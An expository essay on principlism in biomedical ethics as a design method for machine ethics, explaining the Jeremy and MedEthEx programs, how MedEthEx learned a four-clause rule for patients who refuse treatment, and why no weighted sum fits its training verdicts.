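# Principlism as a Design Method for Machine Ethics

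## The four principles and the missing rule for conflicts between them

Principlism is an approach to medical ethics based on four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became one of the most influential textbooks in the field. Since 2005, several research groups have tried to build software that uses these principles to advise on ethical dilemmas. Their work is part of machine ethics, the attempt to make machines treat people in ethically acceptable ways. Any such program has to handle cases where the principles conflict, as they often do, and Beauchamp and Childress give no formula for deciding which should prevail. The best-known programs try to learn one from experts' verdicts on particular cases.

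### The principles and the autonomous patient

Beauchamp's *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994) defines respect for autonomy as respecting the decision-making capacities of autonomous people, non-maleficence as avoiding causing harm, beneficence as providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs, and justice as distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly. Beauchamp traces the principles to "the common morality", the norms that all reasonable people share, and to the traditions of medicine. They do not depend on any one ethical theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp is a rule-utilitarian, who judges rules by their consequences, and Childress is a Christian deontologist, for whom some duties hold whatever the consequences. They could write a book together without resolving this disagreement, and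 a programmer can hope to apply the principles without resolving it either.

Autonomy came late to medical ethics, which for most of its history centred on the patient's welfare. The physician Thomas Percival, whose 1803 treatise was the model for the American Medical Association's first code, held that a patient's right to the truth lapses when the truth might prove fatal. Modern medical ethics gives patients much more say, but only over decisions that are really their own. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists three conditions for a fully autonomous decision. The patient must sufficiently understand the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. The decision must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, which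 include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that will probably change over time. Because these conditions are matters of degree, a refusal can fall short of full autonomy by a little or a great deal. The clause about changing values also leaves a doctor considerable room to doubt a decision the doctor dislikes.

### Duties that can give way

Each principle is what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty in *The Right and the Good* (1930), meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross thought that morality rests on several such duties, none of which reduces to another: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. Beauchamp and Childress share beneficence, non-maleficence and justice with Ross and add respect for autonomy.

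Suppose a competent patient refuses a treatment that would clearly help. Beneficence is a reason to press the patient to reconsider, and respect for autonomy is a reason not to. If the doctor rightly accepts the refusal, autonomy has overridden beneficence, but the patient's welfare still matters. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), points out that the label "prima facie" is misleading here, because it suggests a reason that may turn out on inspection to be no reason at all. The philosopher Brad Hooker prefers "pro tanto" ("as far as it goes"), which fits a duty that keeps its force even when a weightier one overrides it.

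This picture suits a computer fairly well. If a duty always counts in the same direction, a program can record how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the only difficulty is combining the entries. Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy reject the premise. They hold that a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another, so no table of duties would determine the right action.

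Ross left it to judgement to decide between conflicting duties. He thought some duties were more stringent than others, for instance non-maleficence more than beneficence, but he did not rank them all. Anderson and colleagues object that appealing to intuition lets people do whatever they feel like and then declare the convenient duty the most important one.

### Balancing and specifying

Beauchamp and Childress at first resolved conflicts by balancing, which means weighing the principles against each other in the particular case and acting on the heavier. Henry Richardson objected that intuitive balancing is arbitrary and lacks rational grounding, and in 1990 he developed the main alternative, specification. Specification means rewriting a general norm as a narrower one with enough detail to guide action. The narrower norm must meet three requirements. Whatever satisfies it must also satisfy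 the original norm. It must add real content, such as when, by whom or by what means one should act, and not merely carve out an exception. The additions must also be relevant to the original norm. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "follow the instructions that competent patients leave for when they can no longer decide." In later editions of their textbook, Beauchamp and Childress adopt specification and keep balancing for the conflicts that remain.

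Beauchamp discusses a doctor who is also a researcher. The researcher owes new knowledge to future patients, while the doctor owes the best care to present ones. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. This may be too strict, because everyone sometimes gains when the same doctor fills both roles. A second specification permits both roles if the doctor tells the patients about them and about any conflict of interest. The duty to disclose is new, and Beauchamp readily calls it an invention. For the patient who refuses a beneficial treatment, Furlan suggests adding clauses to both principles. Autonomy would gain clauses about competence, and beneficence would gain clauses about whether the benefit is certain or unlikely, extreme or moderate. Users of the later programs enter very nearly the same quantities.

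### The checklist objection

K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked the whole approach in a 1990 article, "A Critique of Principlism". According to Beauchamp, they made three objections. First, the principles are little more than a checklist of headings, without the moral substance that lets rules guide practice. Second, no theory justifies the principles or ties them together, so the list is ad hoc. Third, when principles compete, as they often do in hard cases, the underlying theory is too weak to resolve the conflict. Clouser and Gert wanted a single unified theory with moral rules in place of principles.

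Beauchamp concedes part of this, agreeing that principles serve to label and organise, and that they are abstract starting points that need specific rules to complete them, as the textbook had maintained since its first edition. But Beauchamp rejects the demand for one unified theory, and argues that no system of guidelines, whether of principles or of rules, could foresee every conflict or "provide mechanical solutions for moral problems". Beauchamp and Childress have also declined to rank the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they doubt that any ranking would hold up over time. Tristram Engelhardt, by contrast, puts autonomy strictly above beneficence. A programmer could implement that ordering in a few lines of code, but the slightest concern for autonomy would then override any benefit, however large.

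Defenders of specified principlism, among them David DeGrazia, who brought Richardson's method into medical ethics, reply that the principles look like a checklist only until someone specifies them. Richardson argues that once the norms are detailed enough for their context, inspecting them will often show what to do. But specification seems to presuppose the answer it was meant to provide, because anyone writing the clause that makes beneficence yield to autonomy must already have decided that it should yield. Robert Veatch has therefore suspected that each specified norm contains a hidden ranking of principles. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, a 2006 article in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, concludes that balancing is the better method because specification produces a large set of rules.

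Veatch's point seems right, and it also explains why learning from cases looked attractive. If people have to weigh the duties before anyone can write the specified norm, researchers can ask experts to weigh them case by case and then search for the norm that their verdicts imply. But such a norm may not always exist. Furlan defends the uncodifiability thesis, which holds that no finite set of rules captures the relation between moral properties and the ordinary facts of a case. In John McDowell's version, however carefully one drafts the code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically strikes one as wrong. If they are right, no rulebook can be complete, but a useful rule might still exist for one narrow type of dilemma, which is all that the first programs attempted.

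### Reflective equilibrium

Working from cases to principles has a respected precedent in reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls formulated. One starts with considered judgements, the moral convictions one holds most confidently and least suspects of bias, then looks for a principle that accounts for them and tries it on further cases. When the principle and a judgement disagree, one of them has to change. For example, a doctor might start from the conviction that a well-informed patient may refuse surgery, and generalise it to the rule that every refusal is final. Then a patient delirious with fever refuses a life-saving operation. The doctor is sure that accepting this refusal would be wrong, and so restricts the rule to clear-headed refusals. The judgement can also be what changes. A doctor uneasy about a particular refusal may find no relevant difference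 between it and refusals that seemed acceptable, and drop the objection.

Narrow reflective equilibrium involves only principles and judgements about cases. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Beauchamp and Childress endorse, also brings in moral and social theories. Anderson and colleagues say that their method essentially adopts Rawls's approach. They collect dilemmas on which ethicists agree, have a program abstract a decision rule from them, test the rule on new cases and refine it. This is only half of the narrow form, because the rule changes when a new verdict contradicts it, but nothing in the procedure leads an ethicist to withdraw a verdict that clashes with an otherwise good rule.

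### Jeremy, a program with a single principle

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a program for a theory with only one duty before they tried to combine several. The program, named Jeremy after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. The work dates from the time of the first symposium on machine ethics. AAAI (2005), the association of artificial intelligence researchers, published the symposium's papers, including theirs on implementing two action-based theories.

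Jeremy asks the user to name each person whom an action affects, and to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant the result will be for that person and how likely it is. The pleasure estimate becomes a number from -2 (very displeasurable) to 2 (very pleasurable). The likelihood becomes 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, for very, somewhat and not very likely. The program multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products:

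net pleasure of an action = sum over all persons of (pleasure × likelihood)

It then presents the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie. If an action would very probably be somewhat pleasant for one person (1 × 0.8) and has an even chance of being very unpleasant for another (-2 × 0.5), its total is -0.2, so doing nothing, which totals 0, ranks higher. Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of such a program might follow the theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly rather than estimate, be impartial, and consider every possible action.

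They judged the theory itself by four tests:

- Consistency: it must not call the same action in the same circumstances both right and wrong.
- Completeness: it must say how to act in any dilemma one might face.
- Practicality: people must be able to follow it.
- Agreement with intuition: its verdicts must match those of expert ethicists, a requirement that is worth as much as the experts' intuitions are.

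Utilitarianism does well on the first three, but most ethicists think it fails on the last because it can permit violating one person's rights for a greater total good. The standard example is killing one person to save five. On Jeremy's scale, if survival counts as very pleasurable, death as very displeasurable, and every outcome as very likely, then killing scores 5 × 1.6 - 1.6 = 6.4 and refraining scores -6.4, so the program would recommend killing. More careful estimates would not help, because the fault lies in adding everything into one sum.

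Ross's theory separates harm from benefit and makes the duty not to harm the stronger of the two. The Andersons and Armen use this to explain the intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. But without a way to settle conflicts between duties, the theory can fail all four tests. The same action can be right under one duty and wrong under another, so the theory contradicts itself. It doesn't determine what the agent should do, so it is incomplete and impractical. And because people can rationalise their preferred choice, it may support actions that experts condemn. The Andersons and Armen concluded that the ideal theory has several prima facie duties and a decision procedure. Their later programs also keep Jeremy's practice of grading, giving each action a number for how far it satisfies or violates a duty. That single number has to represent intensity, duration and how many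 people the action affects.

### What a designer has to decide

A designer must first decide which duties to include. The Andersons and Armen preferred Beauchamp and Childress's four principles to Ross's seven duties, partly because four are easier to manage and partly because they saw more agreement among biomedical ethicists than in other areas of applied ethics. Their program MedEthEx, which deals with patients who refuse treatment, uses only three of the four, leaving out justice. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, chose principlism because its factors recur across types of case and are easy to translate into machine-readable values. Their pilot also omitted justice. Duties can also be derived from cases on which people agree, rather than fixed in advance, using a method the Andersons now describe on their website, Machine Ethics.

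Scoring beneficence on a numerical scale presupposes some view of what is good for a patient. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that principlism lacks the account of human well-being that both specifying and balancing its principles require. A designer who asks users to rate an improvement in quality of life from 0 to 2 therefore leaves them to decide what counts as good for the patient.

Someone also has to supply the verdicts. Anderson and colleagues take them from ethicists and accept that their system can learn only as far as the experts agree. There is some reason to expect people to agree about cases even when they disagree about theory. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who served on the US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, recalled that its members agreed fairly easily on difficult cases while holding very different moral theories.

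The two teams use different learning methods. The Andersons and Armen use inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. They chose it because they did not want to assume that each duty has a fixed weight, and because logical rules can be checked automatically for consistency. Meier and colleagues object that such methods treat statements as either true or false, struggle when the data are not clear-cut, and would need a long list of convoluted rules to cover real committee discussions. They use a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of named concepts joined by weighted causal links. Both teams had few examples to learn from and wanted a result that an ethicist could read, which made the large neural networks of the time less suitable.

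Finally, programs can differ in the form of their advice. MedEthEx names the preferable action, while Meier and colleagues' system returns a degree of support between 0 and 1. A program could also act on its own conclusion. The Andersons and Armen wanted machines to follow ethical principles themselves eventually, but they gave four practical reasons for starting with advisers. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a limited range of circumstances. The public will probably accept it more easily, because a human still makes the decision. The user can supply the facts of the case, which a machine would otherwise have to gather. And since ethicists disagree about some dilemmas, an adviser can leave those to the user, if it can identify them.

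## MedEthEx, a rule learned for patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx advises health workers on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment the worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind, but can never force the treatment on the patient. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), a conference paper, describes the program. A longer article by Anderson and colleagues from the same year sets out four training cases and the rule learned from them.

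The dilemma arises because a competent patient can still make a decision that is less than fully autonomous. Competence, or decision-making capacity, is the ability to make one's own medical decisions. In practice, doctors must judge yes or no for each decision, and if the patient lacks capacity, someone else decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats it as an open question whether a competent decision is also an autonomous one. A patient may pass the doctor's assessment and then refuse a drug because of a false rumour. The patient may suffer for that mistake if the worker accepts the refusal, but pressing the point makes a patient who had good reasons defend them again.

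### Eighteen kinds of refusal

MedEthEx describes each of the two actions by three duty values, one each for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Anderson and colleagues give every value a specific meaning for this dilemma:

| Value | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | This action will likely cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved quality of life significantly | Not used |
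| -1 | This action will likely cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would likely have improved quality of life somewhat | The worker does not accept the refusal at once but tries again |
| 0 | This action will likely neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| +1 | This action will likely prevent some harm | This action will likely improve quality of life somewhat | The worker follows the patient's wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
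| +2 | This action will likely prevent severe harm | This action will likely improve quality of life significantly | The worker follows the patient's wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |

The autonomy column has no 0 because the dilemma always involves the patient's autonomy, and no -2 because it never goes as far as compulsion. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson give forcing a patient to do something as the example of a strong violation, which would be a -2. They also explain that the duties need degrees because letting great harm come to a patient differs ethically from letting some harm come, and a plain yes or no would hide the difference.

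The answers to three questions about a patient determine all six numbers. For autonomy, trying again always scores -1, while accepting scores +1 or +2, depending on whether the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous. The non-maleficence scores depend on whether the treatment would prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm. If it would prevent severe harm, for example, trying again scores +2 and accepting scores -2. The beneficence scores depend in the same way on whether the treatment would bring no improvement, some improvement or significant improvement. There are therefore 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases.

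This scoring credits trying again with the full effect of the treatment, although the patient may well refuse again. It also gives the two actions opposite values on harm and benefit, so the program can reduce each case to three duty differentials by subtracting the values for trying again from those for accepting the refusal. If accepting would likely lead to a preventable death and a large loss of benefit, and the refusal is fully autonomous, the values are (-2, -2, +2) for accepting and (+2, +2, -1) for trying again. The differentials are then (-4, -4, 3). A positive differential means that the duty favours accepting, and a negative one means that it favours trying again.

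Each differential can in principle be any whole number from -4 to 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 triples. Real refusals produce only 18 of them, or 36 if each case is also counted with its two actions swapped.

### The trainer, the interface and the adviser

The program has three parts, and two different people use them. An ethicist uses the trainer to describe each action, rate how far it satisfies or violates each duty on a five-step scale from "very satisfied" to "very violated", and then indicate which action is correct. The trainer stores these answers as a new example and revises the decision rule to fit all the examples so far.

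The health worker answers questions through an interface and never sees this scale, because someone who knows the patient well may have no idea whether a risk deserves a -1 or a -2. For each duty the interface contains a finite-state automaton, which is in effect a flow chart. Each question is a state, and the answer determines the next state. The last state is either a duty value or a request for more information. An automaton for autonomy might contain questions about the patient's understanding, then external constraints, then internal constraints. Ethicists supply the questions and their order, so the program contains a good deal of ethical judgement before any learning takes place.

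The adviser calculates the differentials from the resulting duty values and checks them against the rule by resolution, an automatic method of proving logical statements. If it can prove that one action is preferable to the other, it recommends that action and gives a justification. Otherwise, it makes no recommendation.

### How inductive logic programming finds a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) produces rules in the form of Horn clauses. A Horn clause has one conclusion, its head, and a list of conditions, its body. Whenever all the conditions are true, the conclusion is true. *Neuro-Symbolic Contrastive Learning for Cross-domain Inference* (2025) writes the general form as

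h ← b₁ ∧ b₂ ∧ … ∧ bₙ

where the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". A clause with no conditions is always true. Several clauses can share the same head, and then they work as alternatives: satisfying any one of them is enough.

The learner starts from positive examples, where the relation it has to learn holds, and negative examples, where it does not. A clause covers an example if the example meets all of the clause's conditions. The learner looks for a set of clauses that is complete, meaning that together they cover every positive example, and consistent, meaning that they cover no negative one. A set that is complete and consistent on these examples can still give the wrong answer for a new case.

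*Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) describes a common way to search for such a rule. The learner starts with the most general hypothesis and specialises it whenever an example contradicts it, usually by adding a condition. In a small exercise from *Inductive Logic Programming in Databases* (2010), the learner needs a rule for who is happy, given that Mary and Joe are happy and Paul is not. The first clause has no conditions, so it classifies everyone as happy, including Paul. The learner adds the condition of being famous, but Paul is famous too. It then tries adding a second condition, which is being rich, being loved by someone, or being wanted in marriage by someone. It chooses being loved, which excludes Paul and is more general than being wanted in marriage.

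In MedEthEx the relation is supersedes(Action1, Action2), which holds when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. Every condition is a lower bound on a duty differential, such as "autonomy ≥ 3". A lower bound of -4 excludes nothing, so the most general clause has all three bounds at -4 and makes every action preferable to every other. Specialising a clause means raising one or more of its bounds. The trainer creates negative examples by swapping the two actions, so they require no extra work from the ethicist. For example, if accepting a certain patient's refusal is preferable to trying again, the reverse is false and serves as a negative example.

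### Two patients and one antibiotic

The conference paper illustrates the learning with two patients who refuse the same drug, an antibiotic almost certain to cure an infection that would otherwise probably kill them. The first patient refuses because of an irrational fear of medication. The worker should try again, since the patient's life is at stake and the decision is not fully autonomous. Trying again scores (+2, +2, -1) and accepting the refusal scores (-2, -2, +1). Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives the positive example, (4, 4, -2), and flipping the signs gives the negative example, (-4, -4, 2).

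The most general clause covers both, so it needs a condition that excludes the second and keeps the first. A bound on autonomy cannot do this, because the positive example has the lower autonomy value. Raising the bound on non-maleficence by one step, from -4 to -3, is enough. Beneficence would do equally well at this stage, but suppose the learner tries non-maleficence first. The rule is now:

- non-maleficence ≥ -3

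This rule is far too permissive, because it makes any action preferable to any other as long as it is not the most harmful choice possible. But it is complete and consistent for the one patient case the program has been trained on.

The second patient refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. Death is just as likely, but the decision is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it. The new positive example is (-4, -4, 3), and its reverse, (4, 4, -3), is the new negative example. The rule misses the positive example, whose non-maleficence value of -4 is below the bound, and wrongly covers the negative one.

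The learner can repair the existing clause by adding the condition autonomy ≥ -2. This excludes the new negative example, with its -3, and keeps the frightened patient, with a -2. For the religious patient it needs a second clause. It starts again without conditions and looks for a bound that excludes both negative examples, whose autonomy values are 2 and -3. Autonomy ≥ 3 does so. The rule after two patients is:

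- autonomy ≥ 3, or
- non-maleficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -2

The test case is a milder version of the second. A patient with the same religious beliefs understands the consequences and refuses an antibiotic that would probably prevent non-severe complications. Anderson and Anderson score accepting the refusal as (-1, -1, +2) and trying again as (+1, +1, -1). The differentials in favour of accepting are (-2, -2, 3), which satisfy the first clause. Those in favour of trying again are (2, 2, -3), which satisfy neither clause. The adviser therefore recommends accepting the refusal, and the Andersons say medical ethicists would too.

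This is the right answer, but the test was easy. If the risk of death does not justify pressing this patient, milder complications do not either. A harder test is a patient who refuses the same drug out of irrational fear and faces the same mild complications. Trying again then has the differentials (2, 2, -2), and accepting has (-2, -2, 2). Both satisfy the second clause, so the rule makes each action preferable to the other. The program needs more training cases before it can recommend an action for this patient.

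### The four training cases and the four-clause rule

The longer article trains the program on four cases. The first is the religious patient with the life-threatening infection.

In the second case, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A medication could relieve some symptoms, but the patient refuses it because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The decision is not fully autonomous because it rests on false information. The worker should still accept it, since too little is at stake to justify another attempt to change the patient's mind.

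The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give a few more months of life, relatively free of pain. The patient believes, against clear evidence, that the cancer is gone, so the worker should try again to change the patient's mind.

The fourth patient has a very large noncancerous growth on the face. It has damaged the patient's career and social life, and simple, safe surgery could remove it. After repeated rejection, the patient has accepted being an outcast and refuses the operation. The doctor believes this resignation comes from depression and that surgery could transform the patient's life. Here too, the doctor should try to persuade the patient.

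| Case | Try again | Accept | Correct action | Differentials for the correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Religious belief, fatal infection | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | Accept | -4, -4, 3 |
| 2. False rumour, symptom relief | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | Accept | 0, -2, 2 |
| 3. Denial, chemotherapy | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | Try again | 2, 2, -2 |
| 4. Depression, facial surgery | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | Try again | 0, 4, -2 |

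With the four reversed cases as negative examples, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if its duty differentials satisfy at least one of these clauses:

1. autonomy ≥ 3
2. non-maleficence ≥ -1 and beneficence ≥ -3 and autonomy ≥ -1
3. non-maleficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ -2
4. beneficence ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ -2

The learning algorithm built each clause around the training case with the same number. Each condition in the second clause, which looks the most arbitrary, can be traced to a particular negative example. Case 2 has the differentials (0, -2, 2). The reverse of case 3, (-2, -2, 2), differs from it only in non-maleficence, so the clause must require a non-maleficence differential above -2. The reverse of case 4, (0, -4, 2), differs only in beneficence, so the clause must require a beneficence differential above -4. The reverse of case 2, (0, 2, -2), is lower only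 in autonomy, so the clause must require an autonomy differential above -2. The remaining negative example, (4, 4, -3), already fails the autonomy condition.

The same holds for the other three clauses. Every bound in the rule is exactly one step above the value in some negative example, and no condition on a different duty could have replaced it. The article mentions that other ways of dividing the space could also cover all the positive cases, and that this implementation prefers to restrict as few duties as possible. However, each of these four cases has only one least restrictive clause around it, so a reader could derive the same four clauses by hand.

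The clauses also cover cases well beyond those used in training. Anderson and colleagues call the second clause's extension "somewhat speculative". They justify it on the grounds that the space contains no known counterexample and that the trainer will tighten the clause if one appears.

### The rule on the eighteen cases

The eighteen cases that can arise don't require all four clauses. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the autonomy differential in favour of accepting is 3, so the first clause applies whatever the other two values are. No clause supports trying again, because the autonomy differential for that action is -3. The worker should therefore accept the refusal in all nine of these cases.

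If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the rule comes down to this table:

| | No benefit from treatment | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment prevents no harm** | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| **Treatment prevents some harm** | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| **Treatment prevents severe harm** | Try again | Try again | Try again |

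The worker should challenge the patient's decision in seven of the nine cases. The third clause covers the two lower rows, and the fourth covers the upper right-hand corner. The second clause covers the two cases in which the worker should accept the decision. Anderson and colleagues summarize the rule in one sentence: a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and there is either any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

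They stress that four training cases were enough to give the correct answer in the other fourteen. Most of those fourteen, however, follow from the training cases without machine learning, if we assume that a verdict stands when the reasons for it get stronger or the reasons against it get weaker. The article itself calls this a commonsense inference. If a worker should respect a fully autonomous refusal even when the patient will probably die, the worker should also respect the eight fully autonomous refusals with less at stake. If the benefit in case 2 is too small to justify a second attempt, a case with no benefit doesn't justify one either. And if the worker should try again with the chemotherapy patient, the worker should also try again in the three cases with more harm, more benefit or both.

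That settles twelve of the fourteen. In the other two, a patient whose decision is not fully autonomous refuses a treatment that would prevent some or severe harm but would not improve their quality of life. A tetanus injection after a deep cut might be an example. Common sense can't settle these two from the four training cases, because the only training patient whose less than autonomous refusal risked harm also stood to lose some benefit. The program recommends trying again because nothing in its training led it to put a condition on beneficence in the third clause. The recommendation seems right, but two cases are little evidence that the method generalises.

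The learned rule also depended heavily on the choice of training cases. Cases 2, 3 and 4 occupy neighbouring cells in the table, where the verdict changes. If the ethicist had replaced the chemotherapy patient with the frightened patient from the conference paper, whose differentials are (4, 4, -2), the verdict would still be to try again. But the second clause would no longer need a condition on non-maleficence, because its bound on beneficence would already exclude the reverse of the new case. The resulting rule would support accepting the chemotherapy patient's refusal. Four examples are enough if they mark the boundary between verdicts, but whoever selects them has to know roughly where it is or find it by trial and error.

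### Discovery or restatement

Anderson and Anderson believe that the rule, "although clearly implicit in the consensus judgments of the ethicists", had never been stated explicitly, and they offer it as evidence that machine learning can discover new and useful principles in ethics. One objection is that an ethicist could have written down the table directly. It has only eighteen entries, nine of them identical, and the ethicist still had to define the duties, set the scales, pick the examples and supply the verdicts.

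A similar rule was also already in print. Anderson and colleagues took their verdicts from their own ethicist and from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose 1989 book *Deciding for Others* concerns decisions on behalf of people who cannot decide for themselves. Buchanan and Brock defend a sliding scale of competence, on which riskier decisions require more decision-making ability. A summary in Stanford University's course notes, *Capacity and the competent patient*, comes very close to the learned rule: if great harm is likely, a patient must show a high level of understanding and reasoning for a refusal to go unquestioned. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) traces the debate over this idea to 1984 and quotes an English court ruling on refusal of treatment: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required".

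Under the sliding scale, a patient who falls below the required level may lose the decision to someone else. MedEthEx determines only whether the worker should raise the matter again with a patient who keeps the final say. Its rule is also more exact, with one threshold for harm and a higher one for lost benefit. If anything in the rule is new, it is this pair of thresholds. The idea that questionable refusals deserve more scrutiny when more is at stake was already familiar, and was argued for at length in the program's main source.

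Anderson and colleagues see the thresholds as support for Ross's view that non-maleficence is a stronger duty than beneficence. Any preventable harm is enough to justify trying again, while a lost benefit has to be large. But this asymmetry comes directly from the verdicts on cases 2 and 3, and the scoring of case 3 is questionable. The article counts the same few months of the chemotherapy patient's life twice, as a harm because death comes earlier and as a lost benefit because the patient could have lived somewhat longer. If the ethicist had counted them only as a lost benefit, case 3 would have had the same duty values as case 2 but the opposite verdict, and no rule based on these three duties could have satisfied both. Counting them only as a harm would have left the rule intact. The finding that harm outweighs benefit therefore depends partly on how the ethicist classified a shortened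 life.

The same patient, who is convinced that the cancer is gone, may not be competent to refuse treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of competence require patients to believe that the medical facts apply to their own situation. The encyclopedia describes a confused woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat her surgeons' warnings but talked about what she would do once her feet had healed, and who therefore might not have been competent to refuse amputation. If the cancer patient isn't competent either, they don't belong in the training set, because the dilemma is supposed to concern only competent adults.

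Experts may agree less on the verdicts than the word "consensus" suggests. Anderson and Anderson believe that bioethicists agree on the answers, but they report no survey. Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 support a standard of competence that rises with risk. Another 12 keep the standard fixed and only require stronger evidence of competence when the risk is greater, and 7 support neither view. Support for a rising standard was broader when Buchanan and Brock were writing, with 6 of the 8 publications from before 1990 in favour. Many of the critics worry about paternalism, because a doctor who thinks a refusal is dangerous enough could always set the standard too high for the patient to meet.

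This dispute weakens MedEthEx less than one might expect. A philosopher who rejects the sliding scale can still agree that a doctor should talk again to a patient who is about to die because of an irrational fear. The 12 publications that call for stronger evidence in risky cases also provide a reason to do so, since a second conversation is a good way to get that evidence. MedEthEx's verdicts are probably less controversial than the theory behind them, mainly because trying again is such a small burden on the patient.

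The dispute affects the program more through its input. Once the worker has classed a refusal as fully autonomous, the rule ignores the stakes, whether they are a mild rash or a likely death. But the worker first has to decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and Buchanan and Brock's argument suggests that the standard for this should depend on the stakes. A worker who agrees will look harder for signs of fear or confusion when a patient refuses a life-saving drug, and will find them more often. Another worker might apply a fixed standard to the same patient, enter +2 instead of +1, and receive the opposite advice. The learned rule can't correct for this, because the difference lies in the answers the workers enter.

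Wendell Wallach (2007), who writes on machine ethics, called MedEthEx a "lovely, little logical system" and added that it operates in "a very confined ethical universe". Both descriptions seem fair. The narrowness helps in a first test because a person can check every answer by hand, but it also left the program little room to discover anything. The case for learning would be stronger in a dilemma with more duties and more possible actions, where an ethicist could judge individual cases but would struggle to write out a complete table. Adding justice with three levels, for instance, would raise the number of cases from 18 to 54. Anderson and colleagues planned to add it if bioethicists agreed about what justice requires.

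## What the MedEthEx rule says beyond its eighteen cases

The MedEthEx rule gives a single, sensible answer in each of the eighteen kinds of refusal. Anderson and colleagues planned to see whether it also works in other dilemmas that involve the same three duties, and they drew its clauses over all 729 possible triples of duty differentials, most of which no refusal can produce. Rules of this form can also rank several actions. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a robot that sorts its possible actions with such a rule and carries out the top one. Applying the rule to other dilemmas and using such rules to rank actions both depend on triples that no ethicist has judged.

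The four clauses are short enough to test by hand. One action is preferable to another if its differentials meet every bound in at least one row:

| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 3 or more |
| 2 | -1 or more | -3 or more | -1 or more |
| 3 | 1 or more | any | -2 or more |
| 4 | any | 3 or more | -2 or more |

### Weights and the autonomy scale

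A weighted sum would be simpler than four clauses. The program would multiply each duty's differential by that duty's fixed weight, and the first action would be preferable if the total were positive. Anderson and colleagues rejected this method as not expressive enough. Anderson and Anderson (2014) add in *GenEth* that the earlier work had formally proved this limitation.

The four training cases are enough for a proof. The correct action must have a positive total in every case, so adding cases together must also give a positive total.

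- Case 1 plus twice case 3 is (-4, -4, 3) + (4, 4, -4) = (0, 0, -1). Harm and benefit cancel out, so the total can be positive only if autonomy has a negative weight.
- Twice case 2 plus case 4 is (0, -4, 4) + (0, 4, -2) = (0, 0, 2). This total can be positive only if autonomy has a positive weight.

No weight is both negative and positive, so no weighted sum fits the four verdicts.

The trouble comes from the autonomy scale. In the ethicist's verdicts, a fully autonomous refusal is accepted even if the patient will die, while a less autonomous one is outweighed by a few months of life. Yet their autonomy differentials are 3 and 2, and a weighted sum can't produce such different verdicts from a one-step difference in autonomy.

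Suppose that a fully autonomous refusal had a differential of 8 instead of 3. Weights of 1.1 for non-maleficence, 0.8 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would then give the right answer in all eighteen cases. For a fully autonomous refusal with the most at stake, the total for accepting is -4 × 1.1 - 4 × 0.8 + 8 = 0.4. This is positive, and the other eight totals are higher. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, the totals for accepting are:

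| | No benefit from treatment | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment prevents no harm** | 2 | 0.4 | -1.2 |
| **Treatment prevents some harm** | -0.2 | -1.8 | -3.4 |
| **Treatment prevents severe harm** | -2.4 | -4 | -5.6 |

The two positive totals are in exactly the two cells where the learned rule supports accepting.

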